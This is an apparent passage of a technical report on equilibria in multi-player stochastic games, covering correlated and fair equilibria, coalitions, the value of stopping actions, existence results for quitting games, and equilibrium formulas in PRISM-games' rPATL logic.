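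The players can do better by making the second round depend on the first. They cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, then cooperate in the stag hunt if both sides cooperated in the first round, and otherwise all stay out. A side that defects gains 1 in the first round but loses 4 or 5 in the second. The threat to stay out is credible because staying out is itself an equilibrium of the stag hunt. The totals are (5, 8), with sum 13. If a user asks whether there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a sum of at least 10, the state-by-state method therefore wrongly returns no.

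### Equilibria with a shared signal

In the radio game with costs, the users could toss a shared coin to decide who goes first. Each would then have an expected cost of 1.5, and neither would want to ignore the toss. No pair of independent strategies gives this result, because users who randomise separately sometimes collide or both wait.

A correlated equilibrium allows such a signal. In a one-shot game, a device draws a joint action a with probability p(a) and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. Formally, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

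Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over all of them. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the device draws each player's action independently. On a graph, the device gives a new recommendation in every round, and the condition must hold in every state.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games. In their example, three cars meet at an intersection, and the path of car 2 crosses the paths of the other two. A car that passes safely gets 5 and a car that yields gets −5. If all yield, each gets −10. In a crash, the car with the right of way gets −100 and the car that should have yielded gets −1000. With or without signals, car 2 yields in the welfare-optimal equilibrium while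 cars 1 and 3 pass, with payoffs (5, −5, 5).

A signal can also raise the total. Suppose the driver of car 2 is reckless and loses only 4.5 when all three cars drive on. Car 2 would lose 5 by yielding, so it no longer yields to the other two. The best Nash equilibrium is then for cars 1 and 3 to yield, with payoffs (−5, 5, −5) and sum −5. With a device, car 2 alone can still yield in almost every draw. About once in 2,000 draws, the device tells car 1 to yield as well. Car 2 cannot tell these draws from the ordinary ones, and if it drove on in one of them, it would crash and lose 1000. This risk outweighs the 0.5 it would gain in each ordinary draw. Car 1 must also be unsure that the way is clear when it is told to yield, so about once in 200,000 draws the device tells cars 1 and 3 to yield and car 2 to pass. All three cars then have reason to obey, and the expected sum is about 4.995.

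This helps only if the real system has a source of signals that the players trust and that keeps each recommendation private. Traffic lights and radio base stations can be such sources, but an attacker and a defender are unlikely to share one.

### Fairness between players

The highest sum may be very unevenly divided. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, social fairness. An equilibrium is socially fair if the gap between the best-off and the worst-off player is the smallest among all equilibria. They compute the following for the three cars with their original payoffs:

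| Criterion | Payoffs of cars 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum, Nash or correlated | 5, −5, 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Smallest gap, Nash | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 | −28.5 | 0.67 |
| Smallest gap, correlated | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fair correlated equilibrium works like a traffic light. Half the time car 2 yields, and the rest of the time the other two cars yield. Without a signal, the cars almost always yield in the fairest equilibrium, so they are about equally badly off.

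The criterion depends only on the gap between payoffs, not on how high they are. In the stag hunt, the gap is 2 when everyone stays out and 3 when everyone cooperates, so the socially fair Nash equilibria are those with payoffs (2, 4), although both sides would prefer (6, 9). Another criterion in the literature maximises the lowest payoff. It would choose (6, 9) here and reject the equilibrium in which all the cars keep yielding. Both criteria, like the sum of payoffs, compare one player's payoff with another's, so they only make sense if the payoffs are in comparable units. Changing one player's reward from euros to cents can change which equilibrium is fair.

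### Why an equilibrium exists

Discounted games always have a Nash equilibrium in memoryless strategies. Fink and Takahashi each proved this in 1964. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) outlines Takahashi's proof, which reduces the game on a graph to a one-shot game in each state.

A guess consists of a memoryless profile x and a number vᵢ(s) for every player i and state s, meant as the player's expected payoff from s. The guess defines a one-shot game at each state, in which a joint action earns player i an immediate reward plus the discounted average of vᵢ over the possible next states. In these games, each player's best replies to what the others do under x give a new set of strategies, and the payoffs those replies earn give a new set of numbers.

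The guesses form a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's best replies to a guess form a convex set. If a sequence of guesses converges and best replies to them also converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the guesses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees a guess that reproduces itself. At this guess, every player's part of x is a best reply in every state, provided that the numbers v are correct.

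The discount guarantees that they are. Suppose the other players' strategies are fixed and player i updates its numbers by always choosing the best action. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019), which proves a version of the theorem for players who care about risk, starts by showing that this update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of numbers closer together by at least a fixed factor. The update therefore leaves only one set of numbers unchanged, which consists of the highest payoffs that player i can achieve against the others with any strategy, memoryless or not. So x is an equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, because the argument covers every state and the strategies ignore the past.

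This last step can fail when payoffs are not discounted and play may never end. In the radio game, suppose we guess that both users wait in every round and each has an expected payoff of 1. Waiting leads back to the same state, where the guessed payoff is 1, and transmitting alone also earns 1, so waiting is a best reply and gives the guessed payoff. But if both users wait forever, each gets 0, and either would gain 1 by transmitting.

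The same argument works for stopping games because, as the previous section showed, play ends within N moves with at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the players do. N updates therefore bring any two sets of numbers closer together by at least a fixed factor, so again only one set can stay the same when updated. Every stopping game therefore has a memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium.

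A more direct argument gives ε-equilibria by cutting the game off after many moves and solving it backwards from the last one, choosing an equilibrium of a one-shot game at each point. If the cut-off changes nobody's payoff by more than ε/2 under any profile, no player can gain more than ε by deviating in the full game. In a stopping game, the bound from the previous section gives a late enough cut-off for any ε. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use this approach to prove that PRISM-games finds ε-equilibria.

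They use ε-equilibria for objectives without a step bound because, as they wrote in 2020, it was an open problem whether exact equilibria always exist for them, whereas ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0. The open problem concerns games in which play may go on forever (see the next section). When a game meets the tool's own conditions, every player's objective is settled with probability 1. If the state also records which objectives are settled, the game is a stopping game, so an exact equilibrium exists.

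### Players who deviate together

All these definitions test one player's deviation at a time. In the signing game, neither person gains by deviating alone from the plan of never signing, but they would gain by deviating together. Subgame perfection removes this bad equilibrium, but it does not remove such equilibria in general. In a single-round game where players move at the same time, it excludes no Nash equilibria.

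*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues) gives an example of this, a public good game. Three players have 10 euros each and invest 0, 5 or 10. The total is multiplied by f and shared equally. With f = 2, each euro returns only 2/3 of a euro to the player who invests it, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest, and everyone's profit is 0. Yet if two players invested everything, each would make (2/3) × 20 − 10 = 3.33, and if all three did, each would make 10. With f = 3, each euro returns exactly one euro to its investor, so every profile is an equilibrium, although the paper lists only two. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, everyone invests everything and makes a profit of 20.

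A strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from which no group of players can profitably deviate together. Brice notes that authors disagree on whether every member of the group must be at least as well off, or whether it is enough for one of them to gain. In the public good game with f = 2, the only Nash equilibrium fails under either definition, so no strong equilibrium exists. A modeller who requires a strong equilibrium may therefore find that there is none.

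PRISM-games instead lets the user group the players into coalitions. Each coalition acts as one player with a single objective, and its action consists of one action for each member. In an equilibrium of the resulting game, no coalition can improve its own payoff by a joint deviation of its members. The stag hunt above treats two of the hunters this way. In the public good game with f = 2, suppose players 1 and 2 form a coalition that maximises their combined profit. Each euro they invest returns 4/3 of a euro to the two of them together, so they invest everything. Player 3 invests nothing and makes 13.33, while players 1 and 2 make 3.33 each.

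But player 1 could hold back its 10 euros and make 6.67 instead of 3.33. The coalition game leaves this out because it assumes that members stick to the joint plan. In earlier work with two coalitions, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call it a clear limitation to assume that agents can, or would be willing to, collaborate in this way. Their later method allows any number of coalitions, so players who would not cooperate can stay separate, but it still assumes cooperation within each coalition.

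A coalition can also randomise as one player. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two doors without seeing the two guards, who can hold a door only if both stand at it. If the guards toss one coin together and keep the result secret, they hold the attacked door with probability ½. If they toss separate coins, this probability falls to ¼, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. The coalition game's answer of ½ is therefore correct only if the guards can coordinate privately in every round.

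The user must also choose the coalitions in advance. Ten players can split into two coalitions in 511 ways, and into any number of coalitions in 115,975 ways. A strong equilibrium is a single profile that withstands deviations by every group of players. Even checking every split would not establish one, because each split may have a different equilibrium profile.

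## What the option to stop is worth

In some games a player can end play at once, for example by accepting an offer or leaving a negotiation. Having such a stopping action can hurt a player when there are others in the game, although it never hurts in a one-player game.

The worth of a stopping action to a player is the player's payoff in the game with the action minus the player's payoff in the same game without it. "Payoff" here can mean either what the player can guarantee whatever the others do or what the player gets in an equilibrium.

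In the first sense, the option's worth is never negative. A player with a stopping action can choose never to use it, so it keeps all its old strategies, and the other players gain no new replies because play ends once someone stops. If two players have opposed payoffs, every equilibrium gives each of them exactly what it can guarantee, so the two senses agree. In other games, they can differ, even in sign.

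### One player and a die

A player may roll a die up to three times and receives the number on the last roll in euros. After the first and second rolls the player can stop and keep the number showing. Working backwards from the last roll gives the best plan:

| Rolls left | Numbers to keep on the next roll | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 3.5 = 4.25 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | ⅓ × 5.5 + ⅔ × 4.25 ≈ 4.67 |

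A player should keep a 4 on the second roll but not on the first, because one more roll is worth 3.5 on average and two more are worth 4.25. Without the stopping action, the player must roll three times and gets 3.5 on average, so the action is worth about 1.17.

That figure is the combined value of two chances to stop, and it is less than the sum of their separate values. A player who may stop only after the first roll, or only after the second, can expect 4.25. Either chance is therefore worth 0.75 by itself, but adds only 0.42 if the player already has the other.

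If the number of rolls is unlimited, the player can wait for a 6, which comes with probability 1. A player who cannot stop must play forever, so the value of stopping depends on the reward for endless play. If that reward is 0, the option to stop is worth 6. If it is infinite, as it is for a player who maximises the reward until reaching a target, the option adds nothing.

### Two players who each want the other to stop

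Kwiatkowska and colleagues adapted a small two-player game from Bouyer and colleagues as an example on which value iteration never settles. In the first state, player 1 can stop or continue. In the second, player 2 can stop or continue. Continuing leads to the other state. Stopping leads to one of two terminal states, one of which is player 1's target and the other player 2's. The payoffs are the probabilities of reaching these targets:

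| | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Player 2 stops | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

Each player would like the other to stop, but would rather stop than go on forever. Suppose play starts in the first state and the players use memoryless strategies, with player 1 stopping with probability p on each of its turns and player 2 with probability q. If q is positive, player 2 will eventually stop, so player 1's best reply is p = 0, which gives it 3/4. If q is 0, player 1 gets nothing unless it stops, so any positive p is a best reply and gives it 1/4. The same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. In every memoryless equilibrium, therefore, one player eventually stops and gets 1/4, while the other never stops and gets 3/4.

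Strategies with memory add no other equilibrium payoffs. Suppose player 1 stops with positive probability at some point that play can reach. Its payoff from there is then 1/4. Player 2 cannot stop later with positive probability, because otherwise player 1 would do better to wait for a while and stop only if player 2 had not. Player 2 also does not stop earlier, since it can expect 3/4 by waiting.

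Now delete player 1's stopping action. Player 2 is the only one who can end the game, and it gets 1/4 by stopping and 0 otherwise, so in every equilibrium it stops. Player 1 gets 3/4. But player 1 can no longer guarantee anything, since player 2 could go on forever out of spite or by mistake. The worth of the action to player 1 depends on which payoff we compare:

| Player 1's payoff | With the action | Without it | Worth |
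|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| In the equilibrium where player 1 stops | 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 |
| In the equilibrium where player 2 stops | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

### Why losing an option can help

Game theorists call this effect commitment. As long as player 1 can stop, player 2 may reasonably wait, expecting player 1 to do so, but player 2 has no reason to wait once that option is gone.

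In the game above, the original payoff depends on which of the two equilibria the players would have played. A shorter version removes this ambiguity. Player 2 decides first and player 1 second, and play ends with payoffs (0, 0) if both continue. If player 1 gets its turn, it stops, because 1/4 is better than 0. Player 2 foresees this and continues, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives (1/4, 3/4). Without player 1's stopping action, player 2 stops immediately and the payoffs are (3/4, 1/4). Having the action therefore lowers player 1's payoff by 1/2, even though this game always ends within two moves.

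The shorter version also has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 plans never to stop, so player 2 stops first. This equilibrium depends on an empty threat, like the plan never to sign in the signing game, because player 1 would stop if its turn came. If player 1's stopping action were deleted, the threat would be credible because player 1 could no longer stop.

This works only if player 2 knows the action is gone. If player 1 secretly loses the action, player 2 still continues and both get 0. Commitment also lowers player 1's guaranteed payoff, because it exposes player 1 to any mistake by player 2.

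Modellers often delete actions to keep a state graph small, but deleting an action that a player never uses in one equilibrium can eliminate another. In the game with two states, player 1 never stops in the equilibrium with payoffs (3/4, 1/4), but removing its stopping action eliminates the other equilibrium. The game then no longer has an equilibrium in which player 2 gets at least 1/2.

### Three players who take turns

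With three players, the option to stop can make every equilibrium depend on memory. In a game that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze studied in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997), each player stops or continues in every round, and play ends as soon as anyone stops. The payoffs depend on who stops:

| Who stops | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
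| Player 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0, 0, 0 |

The game looks the same to each player in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1. A player who stops alone gets 1. A player gets 0 if only the next player in the cycle stops, and 3 if only the previous one does. Dividing all payoffs by 4 turns them into probabilities of reaching a target, so the game can also be written with reachability objectives.

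Suppose the players use memoryless strategies and stop with probabilities x, y and z in each round. If player 1 stops, it gets 1 unless player 3 stops in the same round, in which case it gets 0, so it expects 1 − z. If player 1 never stops, it gets 3 when player 3 stops alone, 1 when the other two stop together, and 0 when player 2 stops alone. It then expects

z(3 − 2y) / (y + z − yz).

Player 1 is willing to stop only if 1 − z is at least this large, which works out as

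y ≥ z(2 + z) / (1 + z²).

When z is positive, the right-hand side is greater than z. So player 1 stops only if y > z, meaning that player 2, whose stopping would leave player 1 with nothing, is more likely to stop than player 3. By the same calculation, player 2 stops only if z > x, and player 3 only if x > y. These three conditions contradict each other, so the players cannot all stop with positive probability.

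Now suppose that one of the players, say player 3, never stops. Player 1 then gets nothing unless it stops, so its stopping probability x is positive. Player 2 gets 3 by waiting for player 1 and at most 1 by stopping, so it waits. But then player 1 stops alone and player 3 gets 0, although it could get 1 by stopping in the first round. The game therefore has no memoryless equilibrium. Flesch and colleagues also prove that it has no memoryless ε-equilibrium for small ε.

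The players do have an equilibrium if they take turns. In round 1, player 1 tosses a coin and stops on heads while the others continue. In round 2 it is player 2's turn to toss, in round 3 player 3's, and then the cycle repeats. Play ends in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/8, and otherwise starts again. The payoffs g satisfy

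g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1).

To check that nobody gains by deviating, consider round 1. If everyone continues, player 2 is next in line, and by symmetry the expected payoffs from then on are (1, 1, 2). Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, compares each player's two actions:

| | Payoff from stopping in round 1 | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
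| Player 2 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 |
| Player 3 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |

Player 1 is indifferent, so it is willing to toss the coin. The other two have no reason to stop. The same comparison holds in later rounds with the roles shifted. A player cannot gain by deviating in infinitely many rounds either, because the other two keep tossing coins and end the game with probability 1. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, because players still have a choice only if everyone has continued so far.

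The players need to remember only whose turn it is. If a modeller adds the turn to the state, the game has three non-terminal states instead of one, and the strategies are memoryless. A program that searches only for memoryless equilibria would miss this equilibrium on the original graph.

The game has many other equilibria of this kind. If player 1 stops with probability r in the first round only, where r is at most 1/2, and the players then take turns as before, the payoffs are (1, 1 + 2r, 2 − 2r). As r grows from 0 to 1/2, the payoffs move from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1) along one edge of a triangle whose third corner is (2, 1, 1). Varying the first round in the same way for the other players gives the other two edges. Solan explains that every point on the edges is an equilibrium payoff. The three players' payoffs add up to 4 in each of these equilibria, so choosing the highest total does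 not single one out.

No equilibrium gives each player 4/3. That would require a total of 4, so play would always have to end with one player stopping alone, since any other ending gives a total of at most 2. But the first player with a positive chance of stopping would get 1 by stopping, and a player willing to stop can't expect more than that from the game. However, if a public random draw at the start decides who has the first turn, all three players have an expected payoff of 4/3.

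Without player 1's stopping action, player 2 would stop alone, since player 3's stopping gives it 0, and the payoffs would be (0, 1, 3). The action is therefore worth between 1 and 2 to player 1, depending on which of the equilibria above is played. It also adds 1/2 to the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee. Player 1 can secure 1/2 by stopping with probability 1/2 in every round, and the others can keep it from getting more if player 2 stops at once and player 3 stops with probability 1/2.

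### Whether an equilibrium must exist

Every stopping game has a memoryless equilibrium, as the previous section showed. When play can go on forever, even a two-player zero-sum game may have only ε-equilibria, as in the zero-sum version of the game of the snowball and the road. The usual question is therefore whether an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0.

If players also collect payoffs in every round, researchers require a stronger condition, called a uniform ε-equilibrium. Solan defines this as a single profile that is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite version of the game and in every discounted version with sufficiently patient players. For games that pay only when they end, and only positive amounts, this is equivalent to an ε-equilibrium of the infinite game, according to Solan and Vieille (2025) in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with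 Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*.

The answer is yes for two players. Mertens and Neyman proved this for zero-sum games in 1981, and Vieille proved it for general-sum games in 2000. For three players, the answer is yes if the game is absorbing, meaning it has only one non-terminal state, as Solan proved in *Three-Player Absorbing Games* (1999).

### Why a small chance of ending does not settle the question

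Discounted games always have equilibria, but their limit may not be an equilibrium of the undiscounted game. In the stop-or-continue game, suppose that the game closes with probability 1/100 after each decision to continue, and that closing pays nothing. Besides the equilibria in which only one player ever stops, there is one in which each player stops with probability about 1/100 on each turn. The game closes before anyone stops about half the time, and each player gets about 1/4. As the chance of closing shrinks to 0, so do the probabilities of stopping. In the limit nobody ever stops, everyone gets 0, and either player would gain 1/4 by stopping.

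If the three-player game closes with probability 1/100 whenever everyone continues, it has a memoryless equilibrium in which each player stops with probability about 1/100 per round. Each player gets about 1, and the game closes before anyone stops about a quarter of the time. As the closing probability goes to 0, the equilibrium again converges to a profile in which nobody stops.

Solan's proof for three players starts from such limits. If the limit profile still ends the game, the players can follow it and punish anyone who departs from it. If nobody stops in the limit, the proof uses the average payoffs in the plays that ended because someone stopped. In the example, each player's average is 4/3, more than the 1 it gets by stopping alone. Whenever every player's average is at least what it would get by stopping alone, there is an equilibrium in which players take turns. The proof shows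 that this always holds in the simplest case, where play continues only if all three players continue and going on forever pays them little. It then extends the method to all absorbing games with three players.

The method does not extend to four players. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game in which every ε-equilibrium, for small ε, involves a cycle where the probability of stopping never becomes small. No fixed memoryless profile approximates such a cycle.

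### Quitting games with more players

The three-player game above is a quitting game, the simplest type of game for which the question is still open. In a quitting game, each player chooses to stop or continue in every round. Play ends as soon as anyone stops, and the payoffs depend only on who stopped. If no one ever stops, every player gets 0.

Solan's chapter presents a theorem, proved with Vieille, about quitting games with any number of players. If any player who stops alone gets 1, and any player who stops with others gets at most 1, the game has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in which the players follow a cycle whose length may depend on ε.

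The proof uses a sequence of payoffs, each of which is an equilibrium payoff of a one-shot game where the players receive the next payoff in the sequence if they all continue. In the game above, the sequence cycles through (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). In general, the players might all continue in every one-shot game, expecting a payoff that never arrives, like the radio users who both wait. To prevent this, one player who is indifferent or nearly indifferent between stopping and continuing stops with slightly higher probability. Play then ends with probability at least ε in each round, but a player may gain a little by deviating in any round. The last step is to show that either the total of these gains is small, or some player can stop alone with everyone getting at least 1, in which case there is a simple memoryless ε-equilibrium.

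Solan and Solan (2017) proved, without assuming the two conditions, that every quitting game has an ε-equilibrium if all players see a new random number in each round. Whether they need this public signal depends on the payoffs when one player stops alone. The test is whether every vector q of payoffs that the players might expect if play continues can be averaged with the payoffs from stopping alone so that each player gets at least its own payoff from stopping alone, and only players who get exactly that amount ever stop. In the game with three players, q = (1, 1, 2) passes, because averaging it equally with (1, 3, 0) gives (1, 2, 1).

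According to Munk and Solan's *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, if some q fails this test and no payoffs are negative, the players need no signal, because they can use a memoryless profile and threaten to punish deviators. If every q passes, Solan and Solan's equilibrium uses the signal to decide who may stop in each round, and with what small probability. Three players can replace the signal with a fixed rota, but nobody has shown that four or more always can.

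Solan recounts that every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff if a device can send each player a private recommendation in every round.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Solan and Vieille's paper of December 2025 proves that ε-equilibria exist without signals for a class of absorbing games with any number of players. All terminal payoffs must be positive, and endless play must pay 0. The remaining condition concerns the joint actions that are certain to keep play going. Two of these are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and each set of linked joint actions is called a group. A group is rectangular if it contains every combination of the actions that its members use. If no group is rectangular, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

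For example, suppose two players each have a button, and play ends only if both press in the same round. Three joint actions keep play going: neither presses, only player 1 presses, or only player 2 presses. They form one group, which is not rectangular because it lacks the combination in which both press. The players can end this game gradually. If each presses with probability 1/100 in each round, they need about 10,000 rounds on average to press together, and each presses about 100 times along the way. That is often enough for the other player to check the frequency and punish a player who presses too often or too rarely.

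A quitting game ends as soon as one player quits, so there is no frequency of quitting to check. The theorem does not cover quitting games because play continues only if everyone continues, and a set containing one joint action is always rectangular. Solan and Vieille report that a companion paper proves equilibrium existence for games with several non-terminal states, again with positive terminal payoffs, if the players share a public signal.

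In November 2026, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz showed in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* that ordinary events in a game can replace the public signal. They use "stopping game" differently from this report, to mean a game in which each player chooses when to stop, the payoffs depend on who stops first and when, and play may go on forever. The players may also observe random events as they play. Every such game with three players has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, provided that the expected maximum of the payoffs is finite.

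With more players, the theorem requires that the players never run out of new randomness to observe. A public coin toss in every round is enough, even if the coin is biased, as long as the bias stays the same. It is not enough if the chance of heads is 1/2 on the first toss, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. The probability that heads never comes up is then about 0.29, and the later tosses add almost no randomness. When there is enough randomness, the players can use what they observe over a block of rounds as a lottery to decide who may stop next.

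The theorem does not apply to quitting games with more than three players, because these games have no random events to observe. But a modeller can add a public coin toss to every round by recording the latest result in the state. The new game has an ε-equilibrium for any number of players, although the equilibrium strategies may depend on a long record of past tosses.

Simon and colleagues do not know whether their result for three players extends to four or more without the condition on randomness. Timing also matters, as they cite a three-player game in which players can stop at any moment, not just in separate rounds, and no ε-equilibrium exists for small ε.

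*The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts a recursive method from the theory of repeated games to describe some of the payoffs that players can get in subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of quitting games.

The question is open for games with three or more players and several non-terminal states, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (November 2026). PRISM-games avoids it through the conditions it sets for equilibria.

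## Stating an equilibrium property as a formula

The question "can both robots get across safely?" doesn't specify whether the robots cooperate, how long they have, or what probability counts as safe. PRISM-games takes its questions in a formal language called rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards), in which a formula is either true or false in each state of a game. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Šimaitis, 2013) describes the original logic, for turn-based games where one group of players faces everyone else. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) added an operator for equilibria.

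### What a group of players can guarantee

The simplest formulas are the labels on the states, such as "goal" or "crash", which "not" and "and" combine into longer ones. The coalition operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, which comes from an older logic for games without chance, picks out a group C of players who work together against everyone else. A bound on a probability or an expected reward follows it:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ ψ ]

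⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r}≤x [ ρ ]

The P formula is true if the players in C have a strategy that makes ψ happen with probability at least q, whatever the others do. The R formula is true if they can keep the expected value of ρ, counted in the reward r, to at most x. Either formula can use any of the signs <, ≤, ≥ and >. These are the forms that ψ and ρ can take:

| | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **After P** | X φ | φ is true in the next state |
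| | φ₁ U≤k φ₂ | φ₂ becomes true within k steps, and φ₁ is true at every step before that |
| | φ₁ U φ₂ | the same, without a limit on the number of steps |
| **After R** | I=k | the reward of the state that play reaches after k steps |
| | C≤k | the total reward over the first k steps |
| | F φ | the total reward until φ becomes true |

After P, "F φ" is short for "true U φ" and means that φ eventually becomes true. The logic needs no separate form for "never", because a coalition that keeps the probability of a crash at or below 0.01 also keeps the probability of never crashing at or above 0.99.

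For paths that miss the target, the original logic could also assign zero or the reward accumulated along the path, instead of an infinite reward. In an example from Šimaitis, the lowest expected cost that two agents can guarantee for a task is 100 if missing the target counts as infinite cost. If it counts as the cost accumulated along the path, the lowest is 25/3, because the agents can then start in a low-cost way that sometimes fails.

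To make the meaning exact, we merge the players in C into player 1 and all the others into player 2, as in the coalition games described earlier. The P formula is true in state s if

there is a σ₁ such that, for every σ₂, the probability of ψ from s under (σ₁, σ₂) is at least q.

Player 1 needs a single strategy that guarantees at least q against every reply, which is a slightly stronger condition than the game having a value of q. In the snowball game, suppose the runner only wants to cross the road without being hit. If the runner runs with a small probability δ in each round, they succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, so the value is 1. But no strategy guarantees success with probability 1, because the thrower may throw in the first round in which the runner might run, and a runner who never runs never gets across. Taken literally, ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩ P≥1 [ F across ] is therefore false. Kwiatkowska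 and colleagues treat the formula as equivalent to the value being at least 1, which makes it true. The two readings can differ only when the bound equals the value.

### Adding separate goals

An equilibrium formula splits the players into two coalitions, each with its own goal, and bounds the sum of the two results:

⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩ max≥x ( P[ ψ₁ ] + P[ ψ₂ ] )

Here C wants to maximise the probability of ψ₁ and C′ the probability of ψ₂. Both goals may instead be expected rewards, but the logic does not allow a probability for one coalition and an expected reward for the other. With "min" in place of "max", both coalitions want to minimise their values, which suits goals such as costs or the risk of a fault. The 2018 version had only "max", and the 2020 version added "min".

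The same 2020 paper illustrates the logic with two robots that move at the same time on a grid, each towards its own goal. Four of its formulas follow, in slightly simplified notation.

**A guarantee:** ⟨⟨robot2⟩⟩ R{crashes}≤1.5 [ F goal2 ]

The formula means that, whatever robot 1 does, robot 2 can keep its expected number of crashes before reaching its goal to at most 1.5. The reward "crashes" is 1 in every state labelled "crash" and 0 elsewhere. Since a path that never reaches the goal has infinite reward, the formula also implies that robot 2 can reach its goal with probability 1.

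**An equilibrium bound:** ⟨⟨robot1:robot2⟩⟩ max≥2 ( P[ F goal1 ] + P[ ¬crash U≤10 goal2 ] )

The formula means that the robots have an equilibrium in which robot 1 is certain to reach its goal and robot 2 is certain to reach its own within ten steps without a crash. It bounds only the sum of the two probabilities, but they can add up to 2 only if both are 1.

**A numerical query:** ⟨⟨robot1:robot2⟩⟩ min=? ( R{steps}[ F goal1 ] + R{steps}[ F goal2 ] )

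The formula represents the question "If each robot wants to reach its goal as quickly as possible, what is the total expected number of steps in a cost-optimal equilibrium?" The answer is a number instead of true or false.

**A nested formula:** ⟨⟨robot1, robot2⟩⟩ P≥0.75 [ F ⟨⟨robot1:robot2⟩⟩ min≤5 ( R{steps}[ F goal1 ] + R{steps}[ F goal2 ] ) ]

The formula means "Together, the robots can reach, with probability at least 0.75, a state from which they have an equilibrium that takes at most 5 expected steps in total." The program first finds every state where the inner formula is true, then treats those states as an ordinary target. The outer operator puts both robots in one coalition with no opponent, so the program doesn't check whether either robot would benefit from deviating on the way to such a state. The formula therefore doesn't describe a single equilibrium for the whole journey.

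It is easy to put the wrong player in the coalition. Another nested example in the paper contains ⟨⟨robot2⟩⟩ R{steps}≥10 [ F goal2 ], described in the paper as meaning that robot 2's expected time to reach its goal is at least 10 steps. But by the definition, the formula is true if robot 2 can make its own journey take that long, which it can usually do by staying away from the goal. If the modeller means that robot 2 is slow despite its best efforts, the coalition should be robot 1, the player who would delay it.

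### When an equilibrium formula is true

The formula ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩ max≥x is true in state s if the coalition game has a strategy profile such that

1. the profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium,
2. it is welfare-optimal among these, and
3. the sum of the two expected payoffs from s is at least x.

For "min", the profile must be cost-optimal instead. All welfare-optimal profiles have the same sum, so the formula compares a single number with x. This gives the direction of the sign a large effect. If "welfare-optimal" means the highest sum of all, "max≥x" is true when some equilibrium has a sum of at least x, whereas "max≤x" is true when no equilibrium has a sum above x. (With the state-by-state choice that PRISM-games makes, the tool can miss a better equilibrium, as in the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma followed by a stag hunt.)

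No formula of this kind gives the lowest sum among equilibria of players who maximise. The "min" operator assumes that the players minimise instead. In the stag hunt, the equilibria for maximising players have sums of 6, 6 and 15, and "max=?" returns 15. But "min=?" returns 2, the sum for players who minimise the same numbers.

The definition includes a tolerance ε because exact equilibria may not exist when a goal has no step bound. Suppose the thrower in the snowball game wants to keep the runner from ever getting across. The two players' probabilities of success then add up to 1 under every profile, but the game has no exact equilibrium. If the definition required an exact equilibrium, "the sum is at least 1" and "the sum is less than 1" would both be false. For any ε > 0, an ε-equilibrium exists, so "the sum is at least 1" is true.

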